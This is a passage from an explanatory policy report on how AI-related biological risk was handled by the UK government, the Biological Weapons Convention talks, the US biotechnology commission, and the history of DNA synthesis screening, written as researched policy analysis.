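Several British journalists and campaigners thought a narrow group had captured the government's AI policy. Byline Times (2023) focused on Christiano, whom it described as an evangelist for effective altruism. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the science department did not reply when the paper asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's research centre, whose testing team was a Taskforce partner.

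The campaign group The Citizens pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, which raised £130 million in 2022. Clifford took a sabbatical from the company to work for Sunak.

The government said that Taskforce appointments followed the science department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the public could not see what each adviser had declared, so questions about conflicts remained fair. Most of the criticism was about AI researchers and investors rather than biosecurity specialists such as Nelson. American critics later raised similar objections to RAND's funding. Tests of the models, rather than the advisers' ties, would show whether the biological danger was real.

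Sunak had other sources of advice. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged that the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the science secretary. AI companies had promised in June to give the Taskforce early access to their models, which meant they could influence what it could study. Bengio, who had warned the US Senate about AI and biological weapons in July, was on the Taskforce's board.

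The Biological Security Strategy is the best evidence against giving the resilience network most of the credit. The Centre had taken part in discussions with the officials who wrote it, yet the strategy barely mentioned AI as a biological danger. Three months later, Hogarth made biology one of his two main examples. In between, Amodei had testified and a team of AI researchers had started work in Whitehall. Those events seem to explain the change of emphasis better than the Centre's advice does.

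The network's earlier work probably still helped, because when Sunak became interested he could draw on existing people and proposals. Its members had argued since 2021 that government should prepare for pandemics and AI together, and had worked out what that would involve. Their private advice may have mattered more than the public documents suggest, but neither the Centre's account nor the Taskforce's reports can show that they persuaded Sunak to hold the summit or decided what it would discuss.

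### What lasted

The institutions remained in place after a change of government. McFadden (2024), the Labour minister then in charge of biosecurity, told Parliament that the new government had adopted the 2023 strategy. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during COVID, became science minister. In November 2024 he introduced Hassabis to a cabinet meeting on AI, and he later chaired a panel on responsible innovation in the life sciences.

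By early 2024, the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) had begun testing advanced models before their release. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier Trends Report* on what such models could do, including in biology, and planned a second. Biological testing, which the Taskforce had needed contractors to start, had become a continuing job inside government.

By July 2026 ministers were also much more explicit about the danger. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a report on the previous year's progress, they promised to speed up defences against "AI-assisted biological threats". They worried that attackers might corrupt the biological data used to train AI or interfere with automated laboratories. British officials had also presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, the export control body that Sean Ekins addressed in 2022.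 Meanwhile, health officials were using AI to study drug-resistant tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might infect people.

The government has moved more slowly on rules. Its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA is voluntary for suppliers and customers. Officials surveyed how many were following it and planned to decide within a year whether to put it into law. They also planned to "scope options to legislate" on biological risks from AI when Parliament had time. Keir Starmer's government made these plans but left office later in 2026, so the decisions passed to its successor.

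## How was AI raised at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention's roughly 190 member states make decisions by consensus, so a single government can hold up all the others. No leader can act alone there, as President Biden could when he signed his AI order without a vote in Congress, or largely set the agenda, as Rishi Sunak could at his own summit. Specialists raised AI on the sidelines of the convention's meetings, the ambassador chairing its talks spoke about AI from the podium, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to enforce the treaty. By late 2026, members had provisionally agreed on most of a plan to strengthen the convention, but the published accounts of the talks record no commitment specific to AI.

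### How the treaty works

Members of the convention promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that members may hold biological materials and technologies only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It applies even to pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so a virus designed with AI as a weapon would already be illegal.

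The convention has no inspectors to check whether members comply. Governments began negotiating a binding protocol on verification in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Members do send each other annual declarations about relevant laboratories and activities. They had submitted a record 117 by 9 December 2025, but about 70 countries had sent nothing.

Members review the treaty at a conference every five years, most recently in 2022. They also meet annually, but they disagree about whether the annual meeting can take decisions, and in 2023 and 2024 it couldn't hold substantive discussions. A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, prepares these meetings. It started with three full-time posts in 2006, and the 2022 conference added a fourth until 2027. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a staff of 500, according to UN News' *Terrorists potentially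 target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018).

### The long wait for a science body

The 2022 conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty and gave it 15 days of talks a year until the end of 2026. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces its instructions, which cover seven subjects, including science, verification and international cooperation. The conference also told the group to recommend two permanent bodies, one to review science and technology and one to help countries use biology peacefully. None of these instructions mentions AI.

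Governments had wanted regular scientific advice long before AI chatbots appeared. A working paper for the 2016 review conference, archived by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), included draft text for a Scientific Advisory Committee. In the final week of negotiations in 2022, negotiators kept removing details to reach consensus and ended up with a single sparse paragraph. The treaty therefore still relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from governments (International Science Council, 2025). The chemical weapons organisation was well ahead, with a science board whose temporary working group on AI held its third meeting in September 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

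In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste, Italy, and simulated a meeting of the scientific advisory body that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, to show what such a body could do. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records that they chose AI as the test subject and considered both its benefits and its risks. The exercise had no official standing, but it presented AI as a natural first topic for such a body.

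By 2026 diplomats had settled much of the design. All members could send experts to a large Review Group. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people, serving as individuals rather than government representatives, would do the detailed work, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. The hardest question was whether the experts' reports would need consensus. Some delegations wanted that, although many of them would accept a report that set out the differing views. In 2022 Russia had proposed requiring a science committee to take account of an alternative view even if only one state held it, according to the Russian news site NEWS.ru. Such a rule could help an isolated expert who was right, but it could also let a government weaken a warning about AI that nearly every scientist supported.

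### How an outside expert gets heard

Only states make decisions, so a specialist has to reach them indirectly. The easiest way is to hold a side event in the same building while delegates are in Geneva. The chair or the support unit may also invite experts to brief a panel session. To get an idea into the official documents, a specialist usually has to persuade a government to submit it as a working paper. A government can also give the specialist a seat on its own delegation, which provides access that other outsiders don't have.

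Closed meetings matter most near the end of a negotiation. Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that diplomats did much of their bargaining in August 2026 in small groups behind closed doors. Some delegations had only one person available and couldn't follow everything. A delegate in that position has good reason to welcome a clear explanation from an outsider, but has little time to read it.

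Foreign ministries also move their diplomats every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several people and organisations had worked hard to teach delegates how scientific advice operates. By February 2026, Guthrie thought perhaps only a handful of the officials in the room had gone through that training. One of the main advantages biosecurity organisations have in Geneva is that they stay with the subject longer than most diplomats, though they have to keep repeating the same lessons as delegates change.

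### AI in the negotiating room

NTI held a side event on AI and the life sciences on 13 August 2025 (NTI, 2025), the day the Working Group began two days of talks on scientific developments. In *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), published before the talks, Guthrie used AI as his main example of why the treaty needed better scientific advice. He argued that someone had to work out the implications of an advance as well as identify it.

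Delegates broadly supported the proposals on science, but some objected to naming particular technologies. They expected any list to become outdated and wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic". This was reasonable, since the original treaty has lasted partly because it contains no such list. The objection also made it harder to get AI mentioned in the agreement.

The chair's draft of 1 October 2025 made seven recommendations on science, none of which named AI. Members would watch "emerging and converging technologies", share their findings and use forecasting methods to spot potential misuse early. Nearly all of this was voluntary.

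Outside experts tried to make the draft more specific. The UN's disarmament research institute published recommendations from a panel (UNIDIR, 2026). One panellist wrote that computer scientists and AI engineers without biosecurity training had become a major source of risk. The panellist wanted the paragraph on voluntary codes of conduct to mention "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology". They also wanted AI companies to adopt codes for training and releasing biological models. Cassidy Nelson, the British biosecurity adviser, proposed AI as the first theme for the new science body.

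The suggested model for those codes was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists. The United States had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 its diplomats refused to do so unless the text also mentioned other guidelines. The following August they proposed deleting the reference. China said it could not accept wording weaker than "acknowledge", while Iran preferred "take note". Even voluntary advice to scientists had become a matter of national prestige, so there was little chance of extending it to AI developers.

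In December 2025, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, complained in New Delhi that "science evolves at the speed of light, while diplomats move very slowly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. When he opened the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He called this a security challenge and an opportunity for medicine, and said that closing the gap between such abilities and governments' understanding of them was "precisely why our work here matters". Guthrie's account then turns directly to the day's disputes over wording. Delegates went back on several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent them home early.

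### Access to technology

Many governments care more about getting biotechnology than about restricting it. Under Article X of the treaty, members must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Nobody has defined exactly what that requires, and *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, notes that each member interprets the duty for itself.

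Some importing countries think export controls and economic sanctions break this promise. According to the Iranian news agency YJC, Iranian and Cuban officials held a meeting at the August 2024 session about American sanctions, which they said interfered with vaccine work and scientific cooperation. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon. Guthrie called this probably the most challenging issue before the Working Group.

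The quarrel over export controls is decades older than modern AI, and the session reports don't describe any government dismissing the AI warnings as a pretext for new controls. But many of the safeguards that biosecurity specialists wanted, such as limits on access to biological design tools or pathogen data, would restrict the kind of information Article X tells members to share. A country that already distrusts export controls could easily distrust these safeguards too. NTI's international AI forum was better placed to address that suspicion than an American agency would have been.

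Iran and Russia also wanted rules that would be poorly suited to AI. In December 2025 Iran argued that biological advances with a significant chemical component should fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of the Biological Weapons Convention. Guthrie warned that if the chemical treaty's members likewise left such advances to the biological treaty, neither would cover them. That would be a serious gap for software that designs toxins. Russia had proposed a binding protocol with lists of microorganisms, toxins and equipment. Lists would give inspectors something definite to check, but as Sandbrink had warned in 2023, AI might help people design agents that aren't on them.

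### Trump's plan for verification by AI

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he called on every nation to end the development of biological weapons "once and for all". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades.

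*A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), a post on a disarmament blog, noted that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025) was more hopeful in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He urged governments to stop analysing the proposal's details and use the political opening it had created.

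Guthrie raised two practical problems. If countries shared the system, its training data might include national secrets that could leak. And a government accused of cheating would have little reason to accept the result, since people usually can't see how an AI system reached its output. A more basic problem is that software can look for suspicious patterns only in the information it has, and members have never agreed to the declarations or inspections that would supply it. AI might help analysts search satellite images, scientific papers or trade records, but it can't replace an agreement to allow inspections.

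After Trump's speech, American diplomats encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative, according to Filippa Lentzos in SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. In the Working Group, however, the American interventions on verification that Guthrie reported in 2026 were about its limits. In February the United States wanted a planned new group on verification to consider only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August American diplomats questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Trump's speech had not produced American support for strong verification rules in Geneva, though the diplomats' caution doesn't prove that Washington had dropped the AI plan.

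The verification group might still examine AI. In the October 2025 draft, its tasks included studying scientific developments that could allow new ways of checking compliance. By February 2026, members had reached a clear consensus on creating the group but were still arguing over its exact mandate. The idea did not come from Trump's speech, since it was already in the chair's draft rolling text before he spoke.

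### What the experts changed, and where the talks stand

Specialists had more effect on the planned science body than on anything about AI itself. They explained to diplomats how such bodies work and held a mock meeting. By August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed that the body would report every year instead of only at review conferences, which matters for a technology that changes as fast as AI. But a science committee had been proposed in writing before the 2016 conference, so worry about AI probably gave new urgency to an old request. Guthrie reported no agreement to name AI developers in the codes of conduct or to make AI the first theme.

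The Working Group had hoped to finish in 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. It did not, and Meyer called an extra session for February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). After the August 2026 session, the support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or in informal talks. The figure overstates their progress, because all of the agreement is provisional until members accept the whole document. The text still to be agreed includes sanctions, the role of consensus, and the powers of the annual meeting. Russia and Iran have both blocked consensus before, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention.

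The Working Group has five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting from 14 to 16 December will then choose dates for the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve the plan. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. Funding could also be a problem. Guthrie reported estimates in 2025 that the first phase would cost two to three times the current budget.

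Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had privately begun to wonder whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could set up a science body without first settling the dispute over access to technology.

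## What did the US biotechnology commission make of AI?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) through the defence bill it passed in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The commission worked on how to keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. In April 2025 it asked for at least $15 billion over five years to strengthen American biotechnology, including about $1 billion for safety and security. It supported DNA synthesis screening, as biosecurity specialists had urged, but did not take up their other main request, compulsory safety tests for the most capable AI models.

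### Legislators as commissioners

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), Congress told the commission to review "advances in emerging biotechnology and associated technologies" and to consider what investments the country needed for its security and defence. That statement of purpose does not name AI, but the commission covered it as one of the associated technologies.

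NSCEB's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), lists 11 commissioners. Four were sitting members of Congress: Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who chaired the commission; Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats; and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. The other seven came from industry, universities, and the defence and intelligence agencies. They included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

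An outside adviser such as Tom Inglesby has to find a legislator to sponsor a proposal, but Young and his colleagues could introduce the commission's recommendations as bills themselves, or try to add them to Congress's annual defence bill. The law also kept the commission running for 18 months after its report so it could help get the recommendations passed.

Having legislators on the commission probably also affected its advice. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, so it had to suit both parties. Republicans and Democrats already agreed on competing with China but disagreed on how far to regulate AI.

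### What the staff wrote in January 2024

The commission's staff published four short papers on AI and biology in January 2024. NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) distinguished language models from biological design tools, much as Sandbrink had, and added that only people who understood both biology and computing could use the design tools.

The staff then described three risks. The first was that the United States would fail to use AI in biotechnology and lose ground to its competitors. The second was that faulty models would waste researchers' time and money. The third was that AI would help someone create and spread a harmful agent. The staff didn't call this order a ranking, but a biosecurity specialist would hardly have listed the third risk after wasted laboratory time. They were as cautious about the evidence as Inglesby and Casagrande had been a few weeks earlier, noting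 that very little quantitative research existed on whether AI would help an attacker.

NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024) listed ideas the commission was considering. Most would promote research, for example by giving biologists more data and computing power. Others concerned safety. Under one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would oversee an independent group that assessed the risks of AI models, provided it worked fast enough not to hold up innovation. Under another, the intelligence agencies would report every year on new threats from AI and biology.

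The staff also suggested an office to compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries, so that the government could "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage". Under this proposal, how strictly the government supervised AI in biology would depend partly on how close its rivals were.

### The specialists object

Four organisations replied in April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biological programme, the Federation of American Scientists, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Inglesby and Jassi Pannu helped write their letter. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised much of the staff's work but objected to basing oversight mainly on competition. The organisations agreed that the government should know what its rivals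 were doing, but wanted rules meant mainly to protect the public from the worst outcomes, above all a pandemic.

This disagreement would matter if, for example, tests showed that a new American AI model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a Chinese company was about to release a similar model. On the staff's approach, the Chinese model would be a reason to be less strict with the American one, while the specialists would judge the American model by what it could do. The staff had a serious argument that strict American rules might move the work to countries with weaker ones. But that argument is weakest for the few abilities that could start a pandemic, since an outbreak would reach the United States wherever it began.

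Hopkins and colleagues mainly asked the commission to recommend mandatory testing of highly capable models, before release, for the two dangers Inglesby had raised with the Senate in 2023: revived viruses and new pandemic pathogens. They expected the vast majority of work on AI and biotechnology to go ahead unobstructed. They also repeated Inglesby's call for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, and wanted customers to be required to buy only from suppliers that screened.

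To promote research, the staff had proposed a national network of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists control remotely. The proposal also worried Hopkins and colleagues, because such laboratories would connect AI designs to physical experiments. They wanted the network to check users and samples and keep records of completed experiments from the day it opened.

### The final report

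The commission published its final report on 8 April 2025, after consulting more than 1,800 people. It concluded that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to respond. The report contains 49 recommendations, and the commissioners used "must" instead of "should" in the ones they thought most important.

AI appears throughout the commission's report, mainly as the reason biotechnology is about to become much more powerful. The commissioners expected a "ChatGPT moment" for biology and feared that if China reached it first, the United States would never catch up. They wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource because AI models learn from data. The table gives their proposals on data and safety, with five-year costs.

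| Recommendation | Agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Create a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access for researchers | Energy Department | $700 million |
| Set standards that make biological data ready for AI models | Commerce Department, through NIST | $890 million |
| Sequence the genomes of plants, animals and microbes on public lands | Interior Department | $355 million |
| Build a network of cloud labs | National Science Foundation | $80 million |
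| Keep sensitive American biological data from China | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | No new money |
| Advance safe, secure and responsible research, including DNA synthesis screening | Commerce Department | $1.04 billion |

The first four proposals would cost about $2 billion, nearly twice as much as the one on safety. The largest item in the whole budget was $5 billion for research to make biology "predictably engineerable", so that an organism would do what its designer intended.

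#### Which data counts as sensitive?

The commissioners wanted security built into the Web of Biological Data from the start, with stricter limits on access to more sensitive material. But they defined sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. They were thinking of cases like China's use of genetic data to track Uyghurs. Their examples of non-human data that might need protection were manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which companies may want to keep secret.

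A virus's genome does not identify anyone, so it would not be sensitive under that definition, however dangerous the virus. Biden had asked in his 2023 order whether training AI on government data about pathogens would be dangerous, and Pannu later asked Congress to control a small class of such data. The commission's plan might have accommodated these concerns, because officials would decide most access rules case by case. But the commission designed the plan to stop spying and theft, and gave much less attention to what a legitimate user might do with the data.

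#### A new safety agency

The recommendation on safety was more ambitious. The commissioners complained that responsibility was scattered among agencies that often saw biosecurity as peripheral. The government had taken 13 years to update its guidance on DNA synthesis screening, which was still voluntary for suppliers in February 2025. Like Sandbrink, the commissioners saw the limits of controls based on lists of known organisms.

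The commissioners proposed replacing this system with one body, probably in the Commerce Department. It would look for new risks, enforce screening, license high-containment laboratories, and give scientists a way to report problems without blame. It would also pay for research into safety tools, which might include using AI to judge how worrying an unfamiliar genetic sequence is.

This went well beyond the voluntary guidance of the time and met one of the specialists' two main requests, but it did not include compulsory testing of AI models before release. The new body would test "equipment and advanced tools" in the laboratory, which might have covered biological design tools, but the commissioners didn't say so. They also didn't mention checking users in their plan for cloud labs, although Hopkins and colleagues had asked for this a year earlier.

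The commissioners recalled that many industry leaders called for a pause on large AI experiments after ChatGPT's release, and that the government took a year to set up an AI safety institute. While those leaders thought the danger justified a pause, the commissioners saw the episode as an example of what happens when government reacts too late, because innovators lose time, money and public trust whenever they have to stop unexpectedly. The commissioners presented good oversight as a way to keep biotechnology advancing.

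### China and catastrophe

The section on safety takes up four pages of a main text of about 146, while sections with China in their titles take up roughly 15. Page counts are a crude measure, and some of those 15 pages discuss foreign weapons programmes. Safety is more prominent in the budget. The safety recommendation accounts for $1.04 billion, which is only about 7% of the total, but it is the fourth-largest of the 49 items and one of those the commissioners said Congress "must" adopt.

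The commissioners warned that the future of biotechnology "could be catastrophic" and gave four examples: genetically enhanced enemy soldiers, microbes that eat away at roads and bridges, attacks on American farming, and a rival cutting off the supply of medicines. None of these was a pandemic started with the help of AI. Elsewhere in the report, they raised the possibility of engineered pathogens and called the threat from non-state groups "deeply concerning". But they usually focused on the threat from the Chinese government, whereas Amodei, Casagrande and Inglesby had warned the Senate that AI could put biological weapons within reach of many more people.

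The commissioners argued that American leadership in biotechnology was itself a defence. A country that has mastered biotechnology can detect an outbreak sooner and make a vaccine faster, whoever caused it. That is true, and biosecurity specialists want those abilities too. But beating China would do little to stop a small group from misusing an American AI model and ordering DNA from an American supplier. Stopping such a group would depend on the safeguards the specialists had asked for.

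The report's scope explains part of the imbalance, since the commissioners left most of biodefence to another group, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. That group held a public meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026. Its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) then added AI to a list of technologies it wants the government to invest in, partly because of the danger that people will use AI to create biological threats. The NSCEB also wrote a classified annex, which may deal with weapons at greater length.

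The published report used the specialists' warning as a supporting point in an argument about industry. Congress had asked the commission how to advance biotechnology as well as how to secure it, so the commission had not set out to spread that warning. The specialists still gained from the report, because a bipartisan group that included four legislators endorsed enforceable screening and a well-funded safety agency less than three months after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order.

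Others also read the report as mainly about competition. Alexander Titus, one of the commissioners, wrote in The Connected Ideas Project (2025) that it was built around "one big, blunt truth", that the United States was at serious risk of falling behind. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* opened with China's rise. BIO (2025), the biotechnology industry's trade association, called for immediate action to keep the country in the lead.

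The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supported all 49 recommendations two days after they came out, praising them for promoting innovation, competitiveness and economic benefits. A year earlier, the Federation had signed the letter asking for compulsory AI tests. It may have supported the report because it contained most of what the Federation wanted, but the endorsement also made the absence of compulsory tests easier to overlook.

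### From recommendations to bills

The commission asked for new spending at a bad time. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) noted that the commission had finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff.

Even so, legislators introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers within nine days of the report. The bill would carry out the commission's first recommendation by creating a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy. One of the recommendations on China has since largely become law. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 restricts federal purchases from certain biotechnology companies linked to foreign adversaries. The commission deserves only part of the credit, because a bill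 to do this had been before Congress since early 2024.

On 24 September 2026 the commission announced two more bills, which the National Law Review describes. Young introduced them in the Senate with Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who had chaired the 2023 hearing where Jeff Alstott testified. Bice and Khanna introduced them in the House with Scott Peters, another California Democrat. Three of the five sponsors (Young, Bice and Khanna) were commissioners.

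Both bills concern critical infrastructure, meaning systems so important that the Department of Homeland Security helps protect them. The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act would give the department 45 days to produce a plan for protecting the industry under existing programmes. Within two years of updating its national strategic plan, the department would have to report any important areas still unprotected.

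The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act would extend similar protection to systems that hold genetic sequences and other sensitive biometric data. It would put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, in charge of securing them and training federal staff. This could make it harder for intruders to steal or corrupt data used to train AI, a danger British ministers had raised in July. But as the National Law Review describes them, neither bill would require anyone to test an AI model or screen a DNA order. Legislators put screening in a separate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act.

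The two September bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The commission's 18 months run out sooner, in October 2026, but its four legislators can keep sponsoring its recommendations for as long as they remain in Congress.

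## Why was DNA synthesis screening the first request, and what became of it?

Biosecurity specialists put DNA synthesis screening at or near the top of their requests because most of the groundwork already existed. Some companies had screened orders voluntarily for well over a decade, the federal government had published screening guidance, and the case for making screening compulsory did not depend on any forecast about AI. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Congress had still not passed a law covering other buyers.

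Screening also suited the warning about AI, because an AI system can give advice or propose a design, but someone still has to turn it into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between design and material. The burden of screening there falls mainly on the companies that make DNA, and very little of it falls on AI developers.

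### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory wants a gene from a disease-causing bacterium for vaccine research. A researcher sends a supplier the sequence as a text file, with one letter for each nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds nothing worrying, the company can make the DNA. Here it finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so the supplier holds the order.

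The supplier then investigates the buyer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. Gammack, who heads a company that does this work, describes the process in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask for the same gene, so the supplier can't decide from the sequence alone.

Much of the expense comes from that judgement, which someone with scientific training has to make. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that companies can automate most of the work, but that an order close to a match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". That employee may approve the order, delay it while asking for more information, or refuse it.

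The supplier also has duties after the decision. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide to the federal rules of the time, told suppliers to report orders that might not be legitimate, keep records of purchases, and protect their computer systems. The records could help investigators trace material after an attack, but they also need protecting because they can reveal what customers are working on.

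In the vaccine example, the laboratory would probably get its gene after a short delay. An attacker refused by one supplier could try another, so the system is only as good as its least careful supplier. Specialists therefore wanted the same rules for every company, even though many of the largest already screened orders.

### Twenty years of preparation

Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, which showed that a person might be able to obtain a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history there and describes the next two decades as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private groups. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. According to the genomics institute JCVI, the National Science Advisory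 Board for Biosecurity, the panel that later heard Gryphon's study of gain-of-function research, recommended in 2006 that the government issue guidelines.

Companies acted before the government did. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities. They updated it in 2017. In The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, one chemist said that DNA companies understood the risks and wanted solutions, but that governments were "very slow".

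In November 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, intended to reduce the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial DNA synthesis. HHS allowed 60 days for comments and received 22 responses, according to the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which companies were still not required to follow.

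Many people at the time preferred voluntary rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly, and recommended industry standards that government would encourage. The worry about rigid rules was sensible, and later bills included regular reviews to address it. But under voluntary standards, companies that skipped screening gained a larger advantage as the market grew, because DNA kept getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed.

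By 2019 Gronvall was proposing that all federally funded researchers should have to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. Biden's officials adopted that requirement five years later, and Trump's officials kept it. AI gave her idea political momentum but did not inspire it, since she proposed it more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

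The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced its 2010 screening guidance on 13 October 2023, two and a half weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The 2010 version addressed suppliers of double-stranded DNA. The new *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) also covered RNA and advised everyone who made, sold or used the material. It asked makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory, to check both the sequence and the buyer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR. The guidance was still voluntary, but it gave Biden's staff a recent text to build on when they decided to include screening in the order.

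### How AI made screening more urgent and less reliable

AI strengthened the argument for screening because, if a language model can supply some of the knowledge an attacker lacks, preventing an attack depends more on controlling physical materials. Biological design tools raise a similar concern. Hindustan Times reported that in August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments, but they were further evidence that AI can help design a complete virus.

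Most screening software checks whether a DNA sequence resembles one already in a database. Gammack warned that this becomes less reliable when AI can change a sequence while keeping its dangerous function.

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested the screening software that DNA suppliers use. In computer-based trials, the software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, so the study did not measure the chance of an attack. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out.

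The quick repair is a good argument for maintaining these programs, but it depended on the researchers wanting to help and the companies having time to act before anyone else learned of the problem. An attacker who found a weakness would not warn the companies. And under a voluntary system, nobody could make a supplier install the fix.

A year later the technical problem had grown. The day after the White House issued its policy, staff at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that supports work on DNA security, reviewed recent developments in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). They wrote that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could leave many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They also thought new laboratory techniques had made it necessary to screen shorter pieces of DNA.

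They remained optimistic that better software could keep up, but accepted that screening might one day work less well than they had hoped. They promised to keep adapting their plans, "even if that would mean deprioritizing interventions that we have historically championed". Screening had been a central part of their work, and one of them, Tessa Alexanian, had just joined from IBBIS, where she had worked on its free screening program.

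Some companies are also using AI for defence. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If independent tests support the claim, the model could be useful in benchtop machines, some of which work offline.

### The 2024 framework and the missed deadline

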